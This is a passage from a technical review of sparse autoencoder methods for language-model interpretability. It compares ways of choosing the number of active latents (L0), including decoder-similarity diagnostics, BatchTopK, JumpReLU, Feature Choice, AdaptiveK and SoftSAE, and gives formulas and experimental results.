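The difference also shows when L0 changes during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, gradually moved both to 11, and trained them at that L0 for another 5,000 steps. The SAE that started too high learned the correct features, but the one that started too low kept many wrong latents.

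### Why reconstruction curves mislead

Lower reconstruction error at the same L0 doesn't always mean a better SAE, although the usual plots of error against L0 assume it does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this curve for the correct dictionary of their toy model, changing only how many latents could fire. At every L0 below 11, the correct dictionary reconstructed inputs less accurately than the trained SAEs, including one with an L0 of 1 whose latents bore little resemblance to any feature. This plot could therefore lead researchers to reject a training method that found a language model's true features.

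The toy result gives reason to distrust the plot only below the true L0. At the true L0 of 11, the trained SAE and the correct dictionary coincide. But nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so a researcher can't tell which part of the plot to trust.

*SynthSAEBench* gives a further reason for caution, using synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. When the researchers increased the overlap between features by packing them into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data even better but recovered the features less well.

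### Finding L0 from the decoder

If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their decoder directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to look for the right L0 without knowing the true features. They train SAEs of one width at a range of L0 values. For each SAE, they take the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions, drop the signs and average the results:

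$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(v_i, v_j)\right|$$

They take absolute values because negative components of a feature are as harmful as positive ones. Two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a component of 0.25 along the same extra feature have a cosine similarity of about 0.06. Widespread mixing raises the average over all pairs. The last step is to plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0 and find the L0 at which $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest.

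In the 50-feature model, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed close to the true value when the researchers compressed the 50 features into 40 dimensions. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same minimum, and a wide range of penalty weights produced an L0 near 11 without targeting a specific L0. So a penalty that does not fix L0 can sometimes bring it close to the right value, at least on toy data.

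For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a different measure, so they used over 100 sparse probing tasks, each of which trains a simple classifier to detect a labelled concept from a handful of latents. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Llama's curve had a clear minimum. Gemma's curve rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, where it reached its lowest point. In both models, the bend just before the steep rise was at an L0 of about 200, and probing performance peaked there too.

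This agreement is encouraging but less exact than the toy result. On toy data, the right L0 is at the minimum of $c_{\text{dec}}$, but for Gemma the match depends on locating the bend in the curve, which takes more judgement. Probing may also favour a higher L0 for a reason unrelated to clean latents, because a classifier limited to a few latents gets more information if each fires more often.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from these results that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. They estimate that the right L0 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250, while most of the public SAEs they looked up on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, are below 100. Most newer releases also fall below that range. The Qwen suite uses a $k$ of 50 or 100, and Google recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for its Gemma 3 SAEs. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only a few layers of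 two small models. Their claim is well supported for Gemma-2-2B but is an extrapolation for the other models.

In earlier experiments on GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues tried to predict 61 labelled properties, each from a single latent, and found that performance rose with $k$ and then fell. Latents also became harder to explain with simple token patterns as $k$ increased. Someone who mainly wants latents that are easy to describe might choose a lower L0 than the one that gives the best probing performance, at the risk of getting latents that mix concepts.

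### Each width has its own L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model. An SAE this narrow should represent the 25 most common features, of which an average input contains 7.6. As expected, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, not 11. The latents were cleanest there, but they still contained pieces of the features that had no latent. Setting L0 correctly removes the mixing caused by too few active latents, but not the hedging caused by too few latents overall.

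The same reasoning gives a formula. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain the $i$-th most common feature, an SAE with one latent for each of the $n$ most common features has a correct L0 of

$$k^*(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The correct L0 rises with width, but by how much depends on how quickly features become rare. Consider a move from 16,384 latents to about a million. If frequency falls with rank as $i^{-1.5}$, the correct L0 rises by only half a percent. With $i^{-1.1}$ it rises by 19%, and with $i^{-0.5}$ it becomes eight times as large. Since nobody knows the full list of frequencies for a language model, the practical course is to search again at each width:

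1. Fix a modest width, because sweeps are cheaper there. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train an SAE to convergence grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$, so doubling the width takes about 50% more tokens, and each token also costs more to process.
2. Train SAEs at widely spaced L0 values, for example 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, and calculate $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each. Rule out the values on the steep rise at the low end. If labelled data exist, use probing to choose among the rest, and if they don't, lean towards the higher side of the bend, since too low an L0 damages more latents.
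3. Change the width and sweep again, starting from the L0 just found. A wider SAE should need the same L0 or a higher one, and a narrower SAE the same or a lower one.
4. Compare the widths only after each has its own L0.

The last comparison can use a downstream task or description length, which scores each combination of width and L0 by the number of bits needed to encode the activations. It needs a criterion other than $c_{\text{dec}}$ because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have used $c_{\text{dec}}$ only to compare SAEs of the same width.

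Skipping the second sweep can make an effect of L0 look like an effect of width. In the stitching experiments on GPT-2 Small, the widest SAE had 128 times as many latents as the narrowest, at a similar mean L0. If the correct L0 rises noticeably with width in that model, the wide SAEs were further below their correct L0 than the narrow ones were. Some of the composite latents in the wide SAEs might then result from an L0 that was too low.

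Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to replace the sweep with a procedure that adjusts L0 during training. It starts with a high L0, estimates every 100 steps how $c_{\text{dec}}$ responds to changes in L0, and moves L0 in the direction that lowers $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked very well on toy data but took a lot of tuning on language models. Because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat just above the right L0 and takes many steps to respond to changes in L0, the procedure easily overshoots, and an SAE trained for a while at too low an L0 may not recover.

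### Whether a language model has a true L0

There can be a correct L0 even if there is no correct dictionary width, because the average number of features in an input can be finite even when the total number of features is infinite. Michaud and colleagues consider features whose frequency falls with rank $i$ faster than $1/i$. The rare features then add so little to the average that it can stay finite however many of them there are.

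A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as one feature. The token "short" contains one feature if the model represents the word as a unit, and two if "starts with S" is a separate feature. An SAE can likewise describe the same weekday activation with one latent or several, which changes L0. Toy models avoid the problem because their designers decide what the features are.

A single average L0 may also not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner than at 200 while others had become more mixed. They suspect that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. Consistent with this explanation, JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs in probing tests at high L0.

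On larger synthetic data, even a well-chosen L0 is a compromise. The data in *SynthSAEBench* have a true L0 of 34, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. They judged an L0 of 25 good for most types of SAE. This is consistent with the correct L0 being lower for narrow dictionaries, although they did not calculate the correct value. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but also fire more often when the feature was absent, and no setting avoided both errors. The best SAEs reached about 0.88 on F1, a score that combines the two errors, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on the true labels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, most types of SAE failed even with the true width and L0.

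The decoder measure also has limits. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder direction can match a feature almost perfectly while its latent hardly ever fires for that feature, because TopK selects other latents instead. $c_{\text{dec}}$ can't detect this because it uses only the decoder. Absorption should also raise $c_{\text{dec}}$, because the latents for "short" and other words with the same initial would all contain some of the "starts with S" direction. A high value is therefore a sign of mixing, but L0 need not be the cause.

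Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ as one signal among several, and consider it more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best one. They think it is most useful in fields such as biology and chemistry, where researchers train SAEs on models that have no labelled probing tasks.

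## Sharing a budget of active latents across inputs

Inputs differ in how many features they contain, so even a well-chosen average L0 may not suit each one. TopK gives every input $k$ active latents regardless. The simplest alternative keeps the average fixed but shares the budget of active latents across inputs, so an input with many strong activations gets more active latents than an input with few.

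### BatchTopK

Researchers train SAEs on batches of tokens, often thousands at a time. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token separately. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead pools the activations of all $N$ tokens in a batch, keeps the $N \times k$ largest and sets the rest to zero.

An invented batch of three inputs and four latents shows the difference. With $k = 2$, both methods have a budget of six active latents:

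| Input | Activations of the four latents | Active under TopK | Active under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

TopK keeps an activation of 0.1 in A while dropping 0.6 and 0.5 from B. If the decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors that describe each input completely, dropping an activation of size $a$ adds $a^2$ to the squared error. The total error is then 0.61 under TopK and 0.10 under BatchTopK. In this idealised case, keeping the six largest activations gives the lowest error possible with six activations.

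*Priors in Time* (2025) treats the limit on active latents as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty on each active latent. In this analysis, TopK sets a separate penalty for each input, while BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch. In the example, BatchTopK's cutoff lies between 0.3 and 0.4 for all three inputs, but TopK's lies below 0.1 for A and above 0.6 for B.

Someone who runs the SAE on a single sentence has no batch to rank. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold after training. They take the smallest activation kept in each of many batches and average these minima:

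$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$. At inference, a latent is active if its activation exceeds $\theta$, whatever the other tokens are.

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, using a billion tokens for each SAE. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK did, and the language model's predictions degraded less when the reconstructions replaced the original activations. The number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. It was lowest on the marker that begins each text, which carries little information. They did not test interpretability, though they expected it to be similar to TopK's.

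### A learned threshold for each latent

BatchTopK applies the same threshold to every latent. A latent whose activations rarely exceed 0.3 would almost never pass a threshold of 0.4, even when its concept is clearly present. JumpReLU avoids this by learning a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. If $\pi_i$ is the encoder's output for latent $i$, then

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

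Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train such an SAE with a penalty on L0 itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0$$

JumpReLU's sparsity penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, however strongly it fires, so it doesn't shrink strong activations as L1 does. The number of active latents depends on the choice of $\lambda$. BatchTopK instead fixes the number of active latents in a batch, which determines the effective penalty per latent.

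The thresholds are awkward to train. A tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually switches no latent on or off for a given input, so the loss stays the same and ordinary gradient descent has nothing to follow. But the average loss over all possible inputs does change, because some activations lie very close to the threshold. Its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

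where $I_i$ is the reconstruction error that an activation right at the threshold saves, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of activations there. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this derivative from the activations that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold when those activations save less error than $\lambda$, and lowers it when they save more.

If the latents' directions were perpendicular and there were no noise, keeping an activation of size $\theta_i$ would reduce the squared reconstruction error by $\theta_i^2$. Every threshold would then tend towards $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and a single shared threshold would work just as well. In a real SAE, overlapping features cause weak activations where a latent's concept is absent. Removing these increases the error little or not at all, so a latent with many of them needs a higher threshold.

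Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents at several sites in Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU preserved the language model's predictions at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. Few latents died, and five human raters found JumpReLU and TopK latents about equally interpretable. Both types of SAE had some latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 latents at most, but 80 such latents would add at least 8 to the mean L0.

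The comparison between JumpReLU and BatchTopK is less clear. Bussmann and colleagues found that on GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and preserved the model's predictions better. On Gemma-2-2B, it had lower reconstruction error at every $k$ but preserved predictions better only at $k = 16$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU did better in probing at high L0 on the same model, which is further evidence for using a separate threshold for each latent when many latents are active.

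Bussmann and colleagues see a practical advantage in setting $k$ directly, since JumpReLU requires a search for the right $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already described a way round this search, which replaces the penalty with

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

SAEs trained this way ended up close to their target L0 and reconstructed activations about as well. However, the formula as written squares each input's deviation from the target separately, so it also penalises variation in L0 between inputs, even when their average L0 is exactly on target.

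### Matching tokens to latents

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, describes all these selection rules as ways of matching tokens to latents. A batch of $B$ tokens and an SAE with $F$ latents give $B \times F$ possible matches, and the budget allows $M$ of them. The rules differ in what they restrict:

| Rule | Restriction | Budget |
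|---|---|---|
| Token Choice (TopK) | at most $k$ latents per token | $M = kB$ |
| Feature Choice | at most $m$ tokens per latent | $M = mF$ |
| Mutual Choice | only the total | $M$ |

The names follow those of routing methods in mixture-of-experts models, where either tokens choose experts or experts choose tokens. Mutual Choice is essentially BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues developed at about the same time. All three rules rank matches by activation size, assuming that larger activations matter more for reconstruction. Ayonrinde calls this assumption the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. It holds exactly in the idealised batch above, but Ayonrinde concedes that a small activation may be critical in some contexts.

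Feature Choice addresses a different imbalance, between latents. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined an untrained TopK SAE with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$ on activations from Evo 1, a model of DNA sequences. Even with centred activations, 71% of latents did not rank among the top 64 on any of 100,000 samples. The latents that did had a median variance 2.9 times that of the latents that didn't. Pooling the budget across a batch does not necessarily help a latent whose activations are always weak, but Feature Choice reserves some tokens for it.

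Suppose that each latent in the invented batch may fire on only one token. Latent 1 fires on A, where its activation is 0.9, and the other three latents fire on B, so A, B and C have 1, 3 and 0 active latents. C's reconstruction is then just the decoder's constant vector, and B loses its strongest activation, which is latent 1's. This uses only four of the six available matches, but the more basic problem is that latent 1 has activations on all three tokens and gets the same quota as latents that matter only for B. Quotas of 3, 1, 1 and 1 would use the full budget and select the same matches as BatchTopK.

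Ayonrinde accordingly gives common latents larger quotas. For the latent with frequency rank $i$,

$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

This is a Zipf distribution, which also describes word frequencies in English fairly well. For GPT-2 Small, Ayonrinde estimated $\alpha$ at about 1 and $\beta$ at about 6.8. With these values, the most common latent gets about 14 times as many tokens as the 100th and about 1,300 times as many as the 10,000th. Compared with equal quotas, Zipf quotas gave an improvement of more than 10% in the share of the language model's performance that survives reconstruction.

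The assumed distribution comes from the latents of existing SAEs, whose frequencies may differ from those of the model's features. If an SAE split one common feature into ten latents, its frequency curve would include ten rarer latents instead of one common one. Ayonrinde also suggests that training may create part of the pattern, because latents that fire often early on receive more updates, improve and then fire even more. Quotas based on such a curve would partly reproduce the effects of SAE training rather than the frequencies of the language model's features.

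The experiments used GPT-2 Small and SAE widths from about 3,000 to 25,000. Ayonrinde first trained SAEs with Mutual Choice, adding a loss that gives extra training to latents that fire much less often than the Zipf curve predicts. Ayonrinde then fine-tuned some of these SAEs with Feature Choice. Both the Mutual Choice and Feature Choice SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

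Ayonrinde also reports no dead latents under Feature Choice, at widths of about 6,000, 16 million and 34 million. But TopK had no dead latents at 6,000 either, and the comparison figures for the two larger widths come from other researchers' SAEs, trained on much larger language models.

A dead-latent rate of zero also follows largely from the rule. A latent with a quota fires on its highest-ranked tokens even if none of them contains its concept, so we learn less from a latent being live here than in other SAEs. The guarantee that no latent is dead also depends on the batch size, because the formula can give rare latents less than one token per batch, and Ayonrinde's procedure rounds such quotas down to zero. With 34 million latents and an average of 200 active per token, the rarest latent would get a whole token only in batches of at least about 2.6 million tokens.

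### Problems with a shared budget

When inputs share a budget, the latents active for one input depend on the other inputs in the batch. Suppose that an easier input D, with activations of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, replaces B in the invented batch. The six largest activations now include two from each input, so A and C each have two active latents instead of one, although neither input has changed. To correct for this when counting which latents fire together, *MetaSAEs* (2026) gave each latent its own threshold, chosen on five million tokens so that the latent fired about as often as it did under BatchTopK.

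The fixed threshold removes this dependence at inference, but it can select different latents than training did. The smallest activation kept was 0.4 in the first batch and 0.1 in the second, so the threshold is their average, 0.25. A then has one active latent, B has four, C has two and D has none. Across the two batches, the mean L0 falls from 2 to about 1.7. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the thresholded form as equivalent to batch selection, but the two are strictly equivalent only if every batch has the same cutoff.

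An example with only three inputs exaggerates both problems. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096, where the cutoff should vary much less if the tokens are well mixed. The gap may be larger when someone applies the SAE to a different kind of text, because activations on that text may be generally weaker or stronger than those in training. Anyone reporting L0 for such an SAE should therefore measure it on that text, with the threshold in place, rather than quote $k$.

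A shared budget can also give an input more active latents just because its activations are larger. If C's activations double to 0.8 and 0.6 in the original batch, C gains a second active latent and B loses one, but C contains no more concepts than before. Scaling all activation vectors to the same length, as Ayonrinde did, removes this effect. Even so, the marker at the start of each text received about 10 latents in one of Ayonrinde's SAEs, although its activation vector is identical every time and a single latent could reconstruct it. The number of active latents is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts an input contains.

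Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* that BatchTopK causes an "activation lottery", in which rare but very strong activations displace weaker ones that carry more information. Their method scores every latent over the batch, keeps only a pool of the highest-scoring ones, and then applies BatchTopK within that pool.

On Pythia-160M, pools of three to five times $k$ latents, scored by total activation strength, improved probing accuracy and reduced absorption, but made reconstruction somewhat worse. Pools chosen at random also improved probing at some sizes, so the gains may not come from removing the lottery. Oozeer and colleagues also tested their explanation on synthetic data with rare, strong features. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance there, while their own SAEs did much worse because of training problems they had not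 yet solved. They had not measured which features either method recovered, so the lottery remains a plausible hypothesis.

### What still has to be set by hand

None of these methods sets the average number of active latents or the width automatically. Bussmann and colleagues picked $k$ values of 16, 32 and 64 and tried four widths on GPT-2 Small. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses BatchTopK, with a width of 3,000 and $k$ of 50, to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. JumpReLU replaces $k$ with $\lambda$ or a target L0, and Feature Choice adds two more hyperparameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

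A badly chosen average L0 still does harm when an SAE can use more latents on some inputs than on others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed the damage from too low an L0 in BatchTopK SAEs, which already allow this variation.

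## Setting the number of active latents for each input

BatchTopK and JumpReLU let L0 vary between inputs, but only as a side effect of their thresholds. Other methods set the number of latents for each input explicitly. AdaptiveK bases it on an estimate of the text's complexity, SoftSAE trains a small network to choose $k$, sparsemax SAEs derive it from the gaps between the latents' scores, and matching pursuit adds one latent at a time until the reconstruction is good enough.

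An input's complexity, the number of concepts it contains and the number of latents an SAE needs to reconstruct it can differ. The usual argument for these methods is that a complex input contains more concepts and therefore needs more latents, which treats the three quantities as one. One example text in the AdaptiveK paper, a list of French job titles, has a complexity score of only 1.2 out of 10 but names shop assistants, ski-lift staff, kitchen staff, dairy workers and customs investigators. The number of latents an input needs also depends on the dictionary, because a single latent can represent a combination of concepts, such as "red triangle".

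### Predicting k from the complexity of a text

Yao and colleagues first had GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rate the complexity of 260,000 passages of 1,024 tokens on a scale from 0 to 10. Their prompt weights conceptual density at 25%, vocabulary and syntax at 20% each, specialist knowledge at 15%, and logical structure and dependence on outside context at 10% each. The number of distinct concepts is only one of five items under conceptual density.

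They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the studied model's activation $x$ at the last token of the passage:

$$c = w^\top x + b$$

They fitted $w$ and $b$ by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. On Pythia-70M, the predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with GPT-4.1-mini's scores and a typical error of 1.4 points. More flexible models performed about the same, with a correlation of 0.74 for a small neural network and 0.71 for a set of decision trees.

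An S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, turns the predicted score into a number of latents:

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + \exp\left[-s\left(\frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - 0.5\right)\right]}$$

By default, the limits on $k$ are 20 and 320, the steepness $s$ is 6, and scores run from 0 to 10. A text with a score of 2 gets $20 + 300/(1 + e^{1.8})$, or about 63 latents, and a text with a score of 8 gets about 277. Scores of 0 and 10 give about 34 and 306 latents rather than 20 and 320, because the curve only approaches its limits.

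The probe's errors further narrow the range of latent counts. The list of job titles would have received 48 latents for its actual score of 1.2, but the probe predicted 3.2, so it received 95. On Gemma-2-2B, texts with actual scores between 0 and 2 received 112 latents on average, although those scores would have given them at most 63.

Training has three phases:

1. Fit the probe to GPT-4.1-mini's scores.
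2. Freeze the probe and train the SAE, using the probe's $k$ for each text. The loss combines reconstruction error, a small L1 penalty and a term that revives dead latents.
3. For the last tenth of training, train the probe and the SAE together, with a penalty that keeps the probe close to its original weights.

As far as Yao and colleagues' description goes, poor reconstruction of a text doesn't raise its $k$ in the third phase. A hard TopK rule gives gradient descent no information about whether a larger $k$ would help, and they describe no substitute for that information. AdaptiveK therefore sets $k$ by complexity, and $k$ reflects the other two quantities only to the extent that they rise and fall with complexity.

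#### Did the baselines have the same budget?

Yao and colleagues report that, at equal sparsity, AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other types of SAE on eight language models. However, AdaptiveK's mean $k$ was between 214 and 216 on every model, while the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka baselines used $k$ values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Comparing them at equal sparsity therefore requires interpolating between the baselines' results at $k = 160$ and $k = 320$.

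The paper's introductory example is a less balanced comparison, between a TopK SAE fixed at 80 active latents and AdaptiveK, which "dynamically scales from 103 to 394". The 394 is probably a misprint for 294, the value in the accompanying chart, since $k$ can't exceed 320. AdaptiveK gave all six texts in the chart more than 80 latents, including 103 and 91 for the two simplest, so the example doesn't show that it divides the same total budget better.

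A comparison of interpretability has the same problem. On a biomedical text, AdaptiveK's latents responded mostly to technical terms, while those of a TopK SAE with $k = 80$ also responded to words such as "been" and "aimed". Yao and colleagues write that TopK did worse "despite employing more features", but AdaptiveK probably used far more than 80 latents on such a text.

Their own test of the steepness setting on Gemma-2-2B gives better evidence on whether the variation in $k$ matters. A low steepness gives every text a similar $k$, and a high one separates simple and complex texts more sharply:

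| Steepness | Range of $k$ | Mean $k$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 |

Raising the steepness from 2 to 6 increased the variance explained by only 0.005, and the mean $k$ also rose by 26. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues raised the upper limit on $k$ from 320 to 480, which increased the mean from 214 to 313 and the variance explained from 0.743 to 0.768. At that rate, 26 extra latents would add about 0.007, more than the gain from the steeper curve. So on this model, matching $k$ more closely to complexity brought no visible benefit to reconstruction. The results also show, as Yao and colleagues argue, that the method is robust to the choice of steepness.

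That leaves AdaptiveK's lead over the baselines unexplained, but short training may be one reason. Each SAE was trained on 250,000 activations in batches of 2,048, or about 122 steps, while the public SAEs in the paper's absorption comparison had 2,000 times as much data. After so few steps, AdaptiveK may be ahead because it improves faster early on, rather than because it would be better after longer training.

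AdaptiveK also did well on tests of the latents themselves. It had less absorption than the public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and in fact-editing tests it was better than TopK at changing one attribute of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others intact. But its mean $k$ is in the range of 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider right for a middle layer of that model. Comparing it with a TopK SAE trained in the same way with $k = 215$ would show how much of the result comes from this average.

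#### A score for the text, a budget for one token

GPT-4.1-mini scores a whole passage, but the SAE reconstructs one activation, at the passage's last token, which may represent only some of what the passage contains. Yao and colleagues also tested other positions on Gemma-2-9B, and report a $k$ of 267 at the tenth token and 290 at the thousandth. Reconstruction quality was steady across positions, which they take as evidence that the method works for individual tokens. But when the model has read only ten tokens, the probe can hardly be measuring the complexity of a 1,024-token passage, and the small range of $k$ is little evidence that it adapts to single tokens.

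The researcher still sets the width, the limits on $k$, the steepness, the weights in the prompt and several loss weights. Mean L0 cannot be set directly, because it depends on the limits and the mix of texts. Raising the upper limit to 640 almost doubled mean L0, to 415. Yao and colleagues calculate that training one AdaptiveK SAE takes less than a sixth of the time needed to train baselines at six sparsity levels, but researchers save that time only if the default limits give a suitable mean L0.

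### Training a network to choose k

SoftSAE needs no complexity scores, because Stępień and colleagues train the choice of $k$ together with the rest of the SAE. A neural network with one hidden layer takes the activation $x$ as input, and a sigmoid $\sigma$ limits its output to between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{k} = k_{\max}\,\sigma(\text{MLP}(x))$$

Training this network requires the reconstruction error to respond to small changes in $\hat{k}$. Under a hard TopK rule it doesn't, because each latent is either kept or dropped. During training, a Soft Top-K operator therefore gives each latent a weight $p_i$ between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to $\hat{k}$, and multiplies the latent's activation by its weight. If $\hat{k}$ is 2.3, for example, four latents might have weights of 0.98, 0.92, 0.30 and 0.10. Increasing $\hat{k}$ slightly raises the weights, and the resulting change in error shows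 whether the input benefits from more latents.

More latents nearly always lower the error, so without a further constraint the network would push $\hat{k}$ towards its maximum on every input. Stępień and colleagues add a penalty based on the softplus function:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}]$ is the average over inputs and $k$ is the researcher's chosen budget. Softplus is a smooth version of a penalty that is zero below the budget and rises linearly above it. Without the smoothing, the slope would jump from 0 to 1 at the budget, which is where training tends to settle. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 5$, the slope is below 0.01 when the average is one latent under budget, 0.5 at the budget and above 0.99 one latent over it. The penalty depends only on the average, so one input can use more than $k$ latents if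 others use fewer.

#### Information in tiny weights

Soft weights could let the SAE use many more latents than $\hat{k}$ while appearing to stay within its budget. A latent with a weight of 0.001 adds almost nothing to $\hat{k}$ but still contributes to the reconstruction. Training could compensate for the small weight by making that latent's decoder direction very long, or by spreading information over thousands of such latents. That information would be lost at inference, when a hard TopK rule discards these latents.

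Stępień and colleagues close this loophole in a final phase of training. They freeze the network that predicts $\hat{k}$, round its output to a whole number and switch to hard TopK. Anything the SAE had stored in the discarded latents now counts as error, so further training has to move it into the selected ones. On Gemma-2-2B, this phase took the last 10,000 of about 146,000 steps. It corrects the dictionary but not the choice of $k$, because the frozen network learned to predict $\hat{k}$ while the soft weights were still available.

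#### What the flexibility bought

Stępień and colleagues report the measured L0 as well as the budget, which makes the comparison with other SAEs much clearer than AdaptiveK's. These are some of their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Budget | SoftSAE: L0 | SoftSAE: variance explained | BatchTopK: L0 | BatchTopK: variance explained | TopK: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
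| 20 | 18.0 | 0.821 | 19.5 | 0.831 | 0.828 |
| 80 | 74.4 | 0.874 | 75.6 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| 160 | 152.7 | 0.891 | 150.6 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| 320 | 302.4 | 0.920 | 302.3 | 0.928 | 0.927 |

SoftSAE reconstructed activations slightly worse than both alternatives at every budget, and at 160 it did so despite using more latents than BatchTopK. One would expect SoftSAE to gain most on reconstruction, since its $\hat{k}$ comes from training on reconstruction error. On image representations from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space, SoftSAE roughly matched the alternatives. It also exceeded its budget of 140 there, with an L0 of 149, despite the softplus penalty.

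SoftSAE does better on measures of the latents themselves. It had less absorption than TopK and BatchTopK at every budget from 40 upwards. At a budget of 80, for example, its absorption was 0.093, compared with 0.159 for TopK and 0.116 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than any of these up to 160, but more than SoftSAE at 320. In tests that switch off the latents for one concept and check how specific the effect is, SoftSAE was the best of the four at 320 and about level with TopK or worse at 80 and 160. These results favour SoftSAE mainly at high L0. There is only one value for each setting, so small differences may not be reliable.

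The extra flexibility lengthens training, which took about six hours on Gemma-2-2B, compared with two and a half for the other SAEs. Stępień and colleagues attribute this mainly to the Soft Top-K operator and warn that it may limit the method for dictionaries of around 65,000 latents, a modest width compared with recent public releases. They also ran an extensive automated search for suitable settings. Besides the width, the budget and the maximum $k$ (twice the budget in their experiments), these include the sharpness of the soft selection, the shape and weight of the penalty, and the length of the hard phase.

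#### What the predicted k responds to

For images, $\hat{k}$ broadly follows how complex a person would call the picture. Single birds on plain backgrounds received low values, and pictures with several objects or printed text received high ones. But when Stępień and colleagues covered parts of complex images with black rectangles, $\hat{k}$ fell less than when they blurred the images or filled in the background naturally. They suggest that the network partly treats the sharp artificial edges as information. Reconstructing these edges may therefore take latents, even though the rectangles remove concepts from the picture.

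The training objective rewards meeting each input's reconstruction need, so this behaviour is not a malfunction. Stępień and colleagues justify varying $k$ by local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent ways in which data can vary around a given input. That number need not equal the number of latents either, since an SAE can span or tile the same curve with different numbers of latents.

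### Deriving the number from gaps between scores

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparsemax SAE, which needs no separate predictor or sparsity penalty. It uses attention, the operation transformers use to weight and combine information from several vectors. Each latent has a learned concept vector, which two linear maps turn into a key and a value. The SAE scores each latent by comparing the activation with that latent's key, converts the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values.

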